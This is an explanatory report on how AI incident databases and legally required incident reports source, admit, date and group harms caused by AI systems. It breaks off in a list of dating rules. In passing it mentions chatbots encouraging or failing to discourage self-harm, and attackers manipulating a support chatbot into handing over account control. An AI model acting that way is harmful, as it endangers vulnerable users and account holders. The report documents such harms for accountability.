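# AI incident databases and legally required incident reports: how harms caused by AI systems are sourced, dated and attributed

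## Two kinds of record of AI harm

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Editors and volunteers compile them from public sources such as news stories, court filings, company statements and notices on city websites. Legally required incident reports are newer. Laws in California, the European Union and a few other places require certain companies to notify an authority when an event is serious enough, and the authority keeps most of what it receives confidential.

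A database entry therefore records what outsiders could learn about an alleged harm, while a legal report records what a company had to tell a government, whether or not outsiders heard of the event. An event can appear in one kind of record and not the other. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database listed a video, purportedly altered with AI, in which a Slovenian surgeon seemed to recommend a parasite remedy. California's law on advanced models does not require anyone to report such a video. Conversely, a developer may file a notice about a failure inside its own laboratory that no journalist writes about.

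The word "report" means different things in AI incident databases and in legally required reporting. A *source report* is one document about an event, such as a news article, that editors have attached to a database entry. A *legal report* is a notice that a company files with an authority.

### The public collections

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, says in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that he started the work in late 2018. The database launched publicly in November 2020, according to its blog. It was then a project of the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that McGregor and others founded for the purpose, now runs it.

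*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) explains why the AI Incident Database was built. McGregor argued that companies kept making the same mistakes with AI because nobody kept a shared record of the failures, and the few lists on Google Docs and GitHub made readers page through links. He wanted people to be able to look up what they were about to build and find out what had gone wrong for others. For example, a social network about to launch automatic translation could search for "translate", which returned 40 source reports in 2020, including coverage of a user who was arrested after a "good morning" post was translated as "attack them". An engineer working on a self-driving car could find the case of a woman in China who was shamed for jaywalking after a recognition system detected her picture on the side of a bus. McGregor also hoped that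 researchers would track how often a type of incident occurs over time, such as in policing, which requires much more from the data than a search does.

The database held a little over 1,000 source reports in 2020. By May 2026 it held 6,173, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), which was given to a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. There are far fewer incident records, each of which covers one event and may have many source reports attached. Their numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026, but this is not an exact count because editors retire a number when they find two records describing the same event.

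Anyone may submit a source report, but few people review the submissions. The AI Incident Database's page about the organisation lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor. It credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and all anonymous submitters together with 156. So what enters the database, and how soon, depends heavily on one person's reading. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incident records for May to July 2026.

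The AIID is also short of money. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) asked firms that sell risk and compliance services to sponsor it, and offered them "direct input into the development of the database" in return. Readers who treat the database as a neutral measure should know about this offer, although nothing suggests that sponsors have influenced an entry.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also grew out of a private list. Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management, built it to understand how AI could affect a company's reputation. It dates from June 2019 and has since become an open resource independent of government and industry, according to *AIAAIC Repository*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The public-relations magazine Influence (2021) described it as a library of more than 700 events since 2012. *Standardised schema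 and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that it had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues by September 2024. An issue is a risk or weakness that has not yet produced a qualifying event.

AIAAIC covers a broad range of events. It has an entry for smog from the gas turbines at a data centre of the AI company xAI, and Agarwal and Nene object that no AI application produced the smog. They would be right under the AI Incident Database's rules, which require the AI itself to have played a part in the harm. The objection has less force against AIAAIC, which has "controversies" in its name. Because the two databases count different things, adding their totals together would be misleading.

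The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, works without editors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, began its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (where AI led to actual harm), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated matter. The OECD warns users that it does not independently verify the articles' claims.

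In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, some ten times the highest number in the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap comes from different criteria for inclusion. For example, an OECD entry of 10 November 2026 concerns a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that automation may eliminate around 800,000 jobs over the next 15 years. The monitor's software labelled it a hazard. Editors at the AI Incident Database look for a specific event with a specific victim, so they could at most have filed it as an issue.

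The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses language models to reclassify the AI Incident Database's source reports, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It is therefore not a fourth collection, and agreement between the tracker and the database is not independent confirmation.

### What the databases took from aviation and software security

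McGregor had two models in mind in 2020, and the older was aviation. In aviation, an *accident* involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an *incident* substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns crew members first. The US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public database of these events, searchable by aircraft, operator, weather or phase of flight, and adds the investigators' report when it is finished. McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, after decades of improvements to safety systems and training. That figure reflects everything that made flying safer, so it doesn't measure how much the record-keeping contributed.

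The searchable archive carried over from aviation to AI well enough, but the investigators did not. An aviation record is based on flight logs and an expert inquiry, while an AI incident record is based on whatever somebody chose to publish. Aviation's settled definitions did not carry over cleanly either, since computer scientists and philosophers still argue over what artificial intelligence is. The AI Incident Database's page *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives this difficulty as the reason for relying on a rule set that grows with experience.

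The word "incident" has a broader meaning in the AI Incident Database than in aviation, covering deaths as well as near misses. In his 2026 talk, McGregor said it was the term left after ruling out the alternatives, because "accidents" and "failures" exclude intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific. The Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which are accidents in aviation terms, are incident number 3 in the database and had 18 source reports attached in 2020.

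The other model is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE), a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. Its main value is that it gives each flaw a single identifier that everybody uses, which lets others add information such as severity scores. McGregor wanted the same division of labour for AI, with the database supplying the identifier and the archive, and outside groups adding their own classifications.

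At first he left incidents without titles, because descriptions change as people learn more and because companies and non-profits would struggle to agree on a wording. Editors now write a title and a short description for every incident record, which makes the database easier to use and gives the editors' judgement more weight than it had in the 2020 design. The comparison with CVE is also inexact, because a software flaw exists whether or not anyone exploits it, so a CVE entry is closer to an issue than to an incident.

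### Why governments require reports

McGregor had expected companies and governments to collect and share incident data too. Eight years later, he judges that this has not happened as he hoped, and he blames liability. A company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand that document to the other side in a lawsuit, so the people who understand a failure best have good reason not to describe it. Governments face a related difficulty, because collecting data on harms may increase what powerful companies have to pay, while few people object to data collection on software vulnerabilities. McGregor bases his argument on court cases and conversations in the field, and gives no figures on how much companies hold back. Still, the incentive he describes is real enough, and it helps to explain why a record built from public sources needs a supplement.

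So far, the law requires incident reports from only a small part of the AI field. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), applies to *frontier developers*, meaning those who have trained or begun to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report *critical safety incidents* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public through a portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The EU AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*, such as a death, involving high-risk AI systems. Older rules cover some AI because it is part of a product that was already regulated. Makers of medical devices must report certain deaths, injuries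 and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, and in 2021 the US road-safety regulator ordered companies with automated vehicles to report certain crashes. These requirements do not form a general reporting system. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and allow for federal incident reporting.

### The basic terms in one example

A self-driving bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka struck a stone wall at 11:31 a.m. on 9 November 2026, the first day of a passenger trial, after it detected a large oncoming vehicle and swerved left to avoid it. Nobody was hurt. The city suspended the service and posted a notice, and the AI Incident Database lists the crash as incident 1825.

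*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the terms used here. An *AI incident* is an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The city's notice is the *source report*. Incident 1825, with its title, date and description, is the *incident record*, which the editors wrote. If the city announces the cause, as it has promised to, that announcement will normally become another source report under the same number, because it concerns the same collision.

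The *developer* is whoever built, trained or supplied the AI system. Here that appears to be Autonomous a2z, the company named in the record's title. The *deployer* is whoever chose, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system in the event. Going by the notice, that is the city, and perhaps also a transport company working for it. If a scammer clones a relative's voice to extract money, the scammer is the deployer. The *implicated system* is the product, model or class of system that played a part, here the ROii bus with its driving software.

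None of these labels assigns fault, and a developer's name in a record means only that its product was involved. The city's notice listed the cause as unknown, and Atherton and McGregor say that the database records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim.

SB 53 would not have required a report of this collision even if it had happened in California, because the law covers frontier models and their developers. A vehicle regulator might well have wanted one. The table compares the three public collections with the two best-known laws on AI.

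| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Who checks it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, in practice often the editors | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Human editors, who do not rule on every factual claim | Anyone |
| AIAAIC | Anyone | An incident or controversy over AI, algorithms or automation | AIAAIC | Anyone, but data on harms only for premium members |
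| OECD monitor | Nobody files; software collects news | A language model's judgement that AI caused harm or plausibly could | Language models sort the news; the OECD does not verify it | Anyone |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers; the public may also file | A critical safety incident | Cal OES | Cal OES, in confidence |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems (the Act's term for those who put them on the market) | A serious incident | National authorities | Chiefly the authorities |

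## How a public source becomes a database entry

Every entry in the AI Incident Database starts with a publicly available document. Under Atherton and McGregor's editorial guide (second version, 1 October 2026), an editor first stores the document as a source report, and only then creates an incident record or adds the report to an existing one. Because the database keeps the evidence separate from the editors' account of it, readers can check the account against the evidence.

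Most of these documents are news articles, but contributors also send academic articles, legal filings and social media posts. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, report 5,866 submissions in total, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. McGregor is among the paper's authors, so this is partly the database's own account. Most contributors submit what they happen to come across in their reading, though some set up keyword alerts or use language models and Google Translate to find sources in other languages.

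### From submission to incident record

In one of the guide's examples, an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in the bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* contained legal errors produced by AI. Suppose a reader sends in a news story about this motion.

The submission form asks for the story's web address, title, author, publication date and full text. It can fetch some of this automatically, but the guide tells editors to treat the result as a draft and check it against the source. They remove menus, advertisements and cookie notices but leave the wording unchanged. The guide treats this step as preserving evidence, so it rules out any unmarked paraphrase or summary. A faithful copy is useful if a newspaper later changes or deletes its story.

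The editor then searches the database for the firm, the case name and distinctive phrases from the story. If it already has a record of the motion, the editor adds the story to that record as another source report. Otherwise, the editor opens a new record. Under the guide, an editor who can't tell whether two stories concern the same event should ask for a review rather than guess.

A new record gets a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and the names of those involved, as far as the sources give them. The wording depends on the evidence. Claims in a pending lawsuit take "allegedly" or "reportedly". If a company admits an event, the editor can state it as fact in the title but should be cautious about anything still in dispute. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, the wrongdoing is still described as alleged. The guide's standard title for defective court filings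 has no such qualifier, so an editor who uses it needs good evidence that the filing contained errors and that AI produced them.

Editors revise a published record if, for example, a later article shows that a forensic report was forged or casts doubt on whether a video was a deepfake. They may reclassify or remove the record if the claim of AI involvement is no longer supported.

### Choosing the source that opens a record

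The guide calls the source that establishes a new record the *baseline report*. It need not be the earliest source. Editors look for the best public document from which they can identify the event, the part AI played, who suffered harm and a defensible date. They prefer sources in this order:

| Preference | Kind of source | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, court filing, recall report, official investigation or company disclosure | Ordinary readers cannot obtain it, or cannot make sense of it without press coverage |
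| 2 | An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable address | A paywall, if an equally strong free report exists |
| 3 | A specialised or local source with facts that appear nowhere else | It only rewrites somebody else's reporting |
| 4 | A firsthand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it | It is a screenshot or repost of unknown origin |

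Editors choose the earliest free-to-read source when several are of similar quality. They can also attach a paywalled article that adds information, but they try not to let a record depend on evidence most people cannot open.

Whatever a source's rank, the editor asks the same five questions about it:

- Does it establish that AI was involved, for example through a named system, an admission or a technical description?
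- Does it establish harm, such as a loss, an injury or a disrupted court proceeding?
- Does it support the date?
- Will it remain available?
- Is its author independent of the parties?

The question about independence matters most for the highest-ranked sources. Atherton and McGregor point out that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did, yet describe who was responsible in a way that protects the institution. The city of Toyooka's notice about its self-driving bus is good evidence that the bus hit a wall at 11:31 a.m., but it would be weaker evidence that the city had supervised the trial properly. The ranking puts a company's own disclosure on the same level as a court filing, which seems generous to companies. The guide recommends combining primary sources with news reports, since journalists are more independent but often rely on partial access or anonymous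 informants.

In the bankruptcy case, the motion is a primary document, but it shows only what the firm filed. Because an invented citation looks much like a real one, the editor would also need a document that identifies the errors, such as a letter of correction, a court order or a news report.

### The five admission tests

A source can be excellent and still describe something that the database does not collect. Before creating an incident record, the editor applies five tests:

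1. **A specific event.** The editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. A general trend fails, and so does a statistic that nobody can break down into identifiable events.
2. **An identifiable AI system.** The source must establish that AI played a part, although the exact model may remain unknown.
3. **A causal role.** The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the system.
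4. **Harm or near harm.** Some person, institution, property or social system must have suffered, or nearly suffered, more than ordinary inconvenience.
5. **Adequate evidence.** At least one source must support the essential event, and the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without turning the record into speculation.

One adequate source is enough for a database entry, a low standard compared with that of an accident investigation. Readers can therefore learn little from an incident number alone about how well the facts have been established.

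The guide also defines an AI system broadly, including the interfaces, sensors, rules, people and working procedures around a model if the model's abilities matter to how the whole system operates. If a chatbot can change customers' passwords, for example, the part that changes them belongs to the AI system even if it is ordinary software.

The threshold for harm is fairly low too. An unjustified account suspension can qualify, and so can a court filing that somebody later corrects. The guide's test is whether the event had a documented adverse consequence "that matters beyond the bare fact of malfunction". Careful editors could easily disagree about that, and the guide allows them to depart from its rules when strict application would make a record less accurate or less fair.

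An event is *near harm* if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard is part of the system. A voice-cloning scam qualifies if a bank employee stops the victim from transferring the money and a source documents both the attempt and the intervention.

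This rule keeps the database from filling up with cases where safeguards worked. It is harder to apply when people are part of the system. A safety driver who grabs the wheel of a test car seems to be doing the same thing as the worker who cut the power. But the guide's broad definition of an AI system can include human operators, which would make the driver one of the car's safeguards. Whether a narrowly avoided crash enters the database as an incident depends on whether the driver is counted as part of the system.

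### Four boundary cases

Language models sometimes invent court decisions. If a lawyer notices an invented decision in a private draft and deletes it, the guide normally treats it as a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the document, it becomes an incident, because the court and the other parties have to deal with it. A client's reliance on the false citation can also make it an incident. The model may have produced the same text in each case, so the number of incidents depends on how often models invent decisions, how carefully lawyers check their drafts and how often someone catches the false citations.

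A paper that shows how an attacker could manipulate a type of model describes a security vulnerability, which counts as an issue. It becomes an incident when attackers exploit it, for instance to make a support chatbot hand over control of someone's account. A failed attack can count as near harm, but only if it put a real target in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the damage. A blocked probe is not enough. The AI system must itself have played a part, so an ordinary break-in at a company that uses AI does not qualify.

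Under the guide, a chatbot outage qualifies for the database only if it interrupts emergency care, cuts off critical access or causes material financial loss. Thousands of complaints aren't enough, because they show how widespread the failure was but not that it harmed anyone. As more people depend on these services for their work, editors will probably have to decide more often what counts as a material loss.

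A data leak fails the test of causal role if no AI system helped to expose the data. The test therefore excludes a case in which a company collects employees' data for an AI project and exposes it through badly configured access controls, even though the employees are harmed and the headline may contain both "AI" and "leak". It also excludes a conventional leak at a company that develops AI. If a chatbot had disclosed the records to a stranger, the event would pass.

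The data leak falls outside the database altogether, while the unexploited vulnerability still goes in as an issue.

### Why issues became a separate category

In the AI Incident Database's early days, collectors left out results that were hypothetical, academic or had caused no real harm, according to the database's account of its history. Two years after the launch, the review queue held a backlog of source reports that did not describe incidents but seemed too useful to throw away. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category for them, the *issue*, defined as an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected".

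The hardest example concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine source reports, but none documented a system misidentifying someone. Editors could have waited for such a case. They could also have argued that the systems' existence alone violated Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But then they would have had to ask whether the people running the checkpoints would have imposed much the same harm without the software, and the event might have failed the test of causal role. If editors could only have admitted or rejected the event, either choice would have been controversial. Filing the reports as issues kept them searchable without deciding whether they described an incident.

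The words "or be detected" matter in this example because systems at the checkpoints may well have misidentified people without any outsider learning of it. An issue may therefore involve harm that has occurred but gone undetected.

When the category went live in December 2022, McGregor and colleagues illustrated it with three headlines. The first was about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. The second was a warning about deepfakes in online relationships, with no specific case. The third was about slight changes to street signs that could fool image recognition, a weakness nobody had yet exploited. The editors called the harm from the Chinese system "inevitable", a prediction that goes further than their definition requires. They also wrote that the decision usually depends on whether somebody alleges that an event meets the stricter criteria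 for an incident, so a harm that nobody alleges is likely to stay an issue.

The two categories follow the aviation and software-security models that the database had used from the start. In US aviation, operators must always report accidents, but reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority demands it. McGregor and colleagues expected AI regulators to make similar distinctions with different thresholds. They also thought that a lower category could encourage companies to disclose first and settle the classification later, particularly if regulators waived penalties. A public database cannot waive penalties itself, so that incentive depends on governments. The same paper introduced variants so that editors would not have to process every repetition of a known failure from scratch.

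### How the OECD monitor processes the news

The OECD also has two categories, but it divides them differently. Its monitor defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm, according to the OECD's methodology:

- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
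- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these. Under these definitions, a near miss is a hazard because no harm resulted, but it would count as an incident in the AI Incident Database. When Mengesha and colleagues checked the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its entries were hazards, with no claim that harm had occurred.

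Since November 2024, language models have made the decisions that human editors make at the AI Incident Database. Once a day, the software retrieves news events from the previous one to four days with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm or risk. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The same two models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, if the software first labels an event as an incident but then labels two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

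Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the severity and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's rank in its own country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any describes the same event.

The OECD says in one place that about 1,000 events a day produce around 10 incidents or hazards, and in another that the monitor detects about 30 a day. Its descriptions of the input also differ. One refers to 150,000 articles, while another OECD post refers to 150,000 news *sources* and over a million stories a day. Anyone calculating what share of AI news ends up in the monitor would first need to resolve these differences.

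Automation makes the monitor fast because no volunteer has to notice a story first, but the way newspapers frame a story can affect how the monitor classifies it. If one article describes an injury and two others discuss what might go wrong next, the vote may classify an actual harm as a hazard.

The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. Coverage of a death linked to a chatbot can continue for years, through a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement. The software also writes its summary when it adds the entry, so a correction published two weeks later would probably produce a new entry and leave the old summary unchanged.

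Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. The search returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. For 2024, the same process reduced eight matches to one case.

Human editors did better, though not perfectly. Of the AI Incident Database's 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were general accounts of the problem, and three were reports of safety tests. Under the current guide, editors presume that failures confined to testing are not incidents, so they might well file the three test reports as issues today.

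### AIAAIC and controversies

AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, relies on people to submit and review entries, but it asks them for a wider range of events. Through its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of anything "driven by or relating to" AI, algorithms or automation, so AI need not have caused the event. It expresses particular interest in demonstrable harm and in controversies or backlashes to which a real or perceived lack of transparency contributed. A public outcry can therefore be enough for an entry even without demonstrable harm, so AIAAIC asks submitters when the event happened or escalated.

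AIAAIC lists a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing copyright when they trained their models. If the infringement took place, the case would also seem to meet the OECD's definition of an incident, which covers the development of AI systems and breaches of laws that protect intellectual property, although Agarwal and Nene object that it may not fit. The AI Incident Database would probably exclude the case because, under its guide, collecting data for AI training does not by itself make an event an AI incident.

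AIAAIC's scope suits people who study public trust in AI and companies worried about their reputation. It is less suitable for counting injuries, because a user would first have to separate the harms from the disputes.

### Harms that never become a public source

A harm can meet every definition and still be missing from these collections. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm and must recognise that AI caused it. A record of it must exist and survive, and must reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's scope. Losses compound across the filters, so if half of all harms passed each one (an invented figure), fewer than two in a hundred would reach the database.

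#### Harms that no journalist covers

Press coverage favours events that are sudden, dramatic and clearly about AI. A fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates will almost certainly enter a database, while a private firm's faulty ranking of job applicants, or a harm that looks like ordinary administration, probably won't. Mengesha and colleagues add that authorities may suppress information about terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons.

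The AI Incident Database doesn't rely entirely on the press, because it also accepts court filings, regulators' notices and firsthand posts. But somebody still has to find and submit these, and in practice most submissions are news articles. AIAAIC has a field for the "media trigger" of an event, which suggests that its entries follow the press closely. The OECD monitor currently uses only press reports, but the OECD is developing a process for open submissions and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

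Changes in what the news covers also affect the monitor. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's data into 14 themes and finds that some receive a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A theme's share can shrink because the harm has become rarer, because other themes have grown faster or because reporters have lost interest, and readers cannot tell which from the share alone. Comparing the collections does not help much either. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor draw on largely overlapping sources, so both are likely to miss the same events.

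#### Harms in places and languages with little coverage

Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent events from wealthy countries, events involving prominent companies and events reported in English. Press freedom and access to court documents also affect what editors can find. The guide recommends searching local outlets and regulators' sites, and using non-English search terms, "when feasible". The database has two incident editors, so they may not be able to do this often. The guide also warns researchers that a lack of records from a country is not evidence that no incidents happened there.

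The OECD monitor processes far more news than any group of volunteers could read, but it draws on what the OECD calls reputable international outlets. Its method ranks outlets within their own country in order to represent different countries fairly. That ranking only determines which articles the software uses to describe an event it has already selected, and cannot add an event that the news service never picked up.

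#### Harms that victims cannot recognise as AI-caused

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. No applicant has the money to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

All three collections would miss this harm. The AI Incident Database requires a source that establishes AI involvement, and a letter of refusal doesn't do that. The OECD monitor only retrieves events that carry an AI-related tag, so a story about unfair lending that never mentions software would not reach its language models. AIAAIC is interested in opaque systems, but people can't complain that a system is opaque unless they know it exists.

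Editors could admit more of these cases if they accepted mere suspicion that AI was involved, but the database would fill with guesses. An audit or lawsuit that forces the organisation to reveal how it made its decisions is usually a better remedy, though it often comes long after the harm began. Some victims will never get an audit or a lawsuit. For example, a person who loses money to a cloned voice and never learns that it was synthetic will report an ordinary fraud, and any news story will probably describe it as one.

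## Where one incident ends and what date it gets

After accepting a source, an editor must decide which event it belongs to and when that event happened. Every later count depends on these decisions. A dozen similar crashes may be recorded as twelve incidents or as one, and a harm from 2023 that comes to light in 2026 may appear under either year.

### Same event, variant or new incident

The AI Incident Database defines each incident by what happened, regardless of how much coverage it received. In an example from Atherton and McGregor's editorial guide, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a local outlet reports it, and a regulator later opens an investigation. The editor adds the regulator's notice to the existing incident record because it concerns the same obstruction. Editors do the same with a lawsuit, recall, sanction or apology that follows from the event, and with later articles that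 add victims or correct figures.

A recall notice usually responds to crashes that editors already know about, but it can also reveal crashes that nobody had made public, and those can become separate incidents.

Suppose that a week later another of the company's robotaxis blocks a fire engine. This is a separate event, so the editor can't simply add the news story to the first record. It may be a *variant*, a distinct event involving the same system and substantially similar causes and harms as a known incident. Editors group a variant with the known incident instead of opening a new record. If the second robotaxi belonged to a different company, the system would be different and the editor would open a new record. The editor could still link the two records as *related incidents*, a looser connection for events that share an important actor, mechanism, lawsuit or response. Such a link is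 not evidence that the events had the same cause.

The variant rule requires more information than public sources usually contain. A news story about a car blocking a fire engine may not explain why the car stopped, and without an explanation the editor can't tell whether the causes were similar. Two cars of the same brand may also run quite different software, since products can change a great deal while keeping their names. Under the guide, editors should prefer the related-incident link when the system is unknown in either event or the mechanism differs substantially.

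The guide also lets editors open a new record for an event that meets all three conditions if grouping it with the earlier one would hide a different actor, a different place, a separate official response or some historical significance. It asks editors to explain such departures in a note. Two careful editors could therefore put the fire engine in different categories, and only one of those categories would add to the number of incident records.

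### Campaigns and their parts

A coordinated campaign can count as a single incident if the source presents it as one bounded operation, with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists an entire phishing campaign as incident 1275. The campaign allegedly impersonated two Australian welfare services and reportedly sent more than 270,000 fraudulent emails in 2025. Analysts said the attackers had used AI to write convincing messages.

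The guide still allows a separate record for one email from such a campaign if that smaller event is independently documented and useful to people searching the database. For example, if a newspaper reported that a pensioner had lost her savings after answering one of the emails, the editor could open a second record with its own date and victim, and link it to the campaign as a related incident. The newspaper story could serve as a source report for both records. The guide tells editors not to create records for every post, image, transaction or target just because they can.

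This arrangement works well for searching, because someone interested in phishing campaigns can find the record of the operation and someone interested in pensioners' losses can find the victim's record. But the records overlap, so a researcher who adds them up counts the pensioner's loss twice. Anyone using the database for statistics would need to check the links between records first.

For influence operations, editors open separate records if the operators, targets, periods or methods differ materially. If a technology company exposes several such operations in a single announcement, that justifies linking the records, but the operations are still separate incidents.

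### Cases that resist being cut into single events

Some harms don't fit these rules well. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), several of whom had worked on the database for years, reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents for cases that strained its editing method. They grouped these cases by type but did not count them, so the paper shows that the problems occur but not how common they are.

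The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of a harm without clear limits in time. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions, so the incident has no exact start date. Its end is just as hard to date, because many children went into foster care and the financial burden on families was severe. The AI Incident Database has one record for the scandal, incident 101. It could in principle have one for every family, each with its own date and losses, but most families' cases probably never produced a public document. A single record is more practical, but a simple count then gives a scandal that brought down a government the same weight as a corrected court filing.

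Disinformation campaigns cause similar trouble because they continue for years and change over time. Journalists often combine many fake videos and articles into one story about a long-running operation, and leave out the details editors would need to create separate records. The database therefore has a broad record about Kremlin-linked entities allegedly spreading AI-generated disinformation in Latin America, but also a narrow one about a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that fake received enough coverage. The current guide says that editors should never set the boundary by a source's headline or rhetoric without independent review, but they can only separate events that the available sources describe separately.

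#### Repeated failures

A widely used product can fail many people in much the same way. The database has separate records for a pile-up in a tunnel after a Tesla braked suddenly and for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But incident 711 concerns a US regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports and investigations often group crashes together without the technical details needed to tell them apart. Under the current guide, editors would normally treat an investigation as a response to earlier events, so they might prefer separate records for the crashes if they could identify them.

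The problem is much larger for chatbots. If a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously misleads one in a thousand of them (both invented figures), it causes 10,000 similar events. Recording repetitions as variants takes less work, but somebody still has to notice and submit each one. A selective archive needs only a few examples of a known failure, but Paeth and colleagues argue that a regulator required to record every case would need a quick way to group similar events. They also see a case for specialised collections, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, whose editors know one type of harm well.

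#### Harms to society as a whole

In incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted that the election was legitimate. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer. Any harm was to public debate and would be visible only across many users.

When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database counted such cases as incidents. Under the stricter 2026 guide, editors should treat a statistical disparity as an issue rather than an incident if the source identifies no specific events, so the YouTube case might not qualify today. The guide also recommends planned reviews over piecemeal changes to old records. Until such a review happens, earlier years may contain a kind of incident that later years leave out, which would distort comparisons between them.

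#### Facts that nobody can recover

Editors often lack facts because companies keep them private, and mandatory reporting could partly fix this. Other facts cannot be recovered. A developer may not have logged what its system did, or someone may have destroyed or corrupted the logs. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reports will have gaps. The link between the system and the harm can also stay uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

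They recommend recording the uncertainty openly. One classification scheme, applied to 188 of the incidents, marks each technical cause as known or potential and includes the relevant source passage and the annotator's reasons. Another, applied to 214 incidents, classifies types of harm. Its developers refined their definitions repeatedly, but annotators still disagreed, partly because of their different cultural and personal backgrounds. The basic incident record has no comparable marking, so a date taken from a court document looks the same as one the editor had to estimate.

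### The six-step order for choosing a date

Each record in the AI Incident Database has one main date. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors work down this list until they reach a date that the evidence supports:

1. The date of the harmful event, such as the day a car hit an object.
2. The date harm first occurred in an ongoing episode, such as the earliest documented discriminatory decision.
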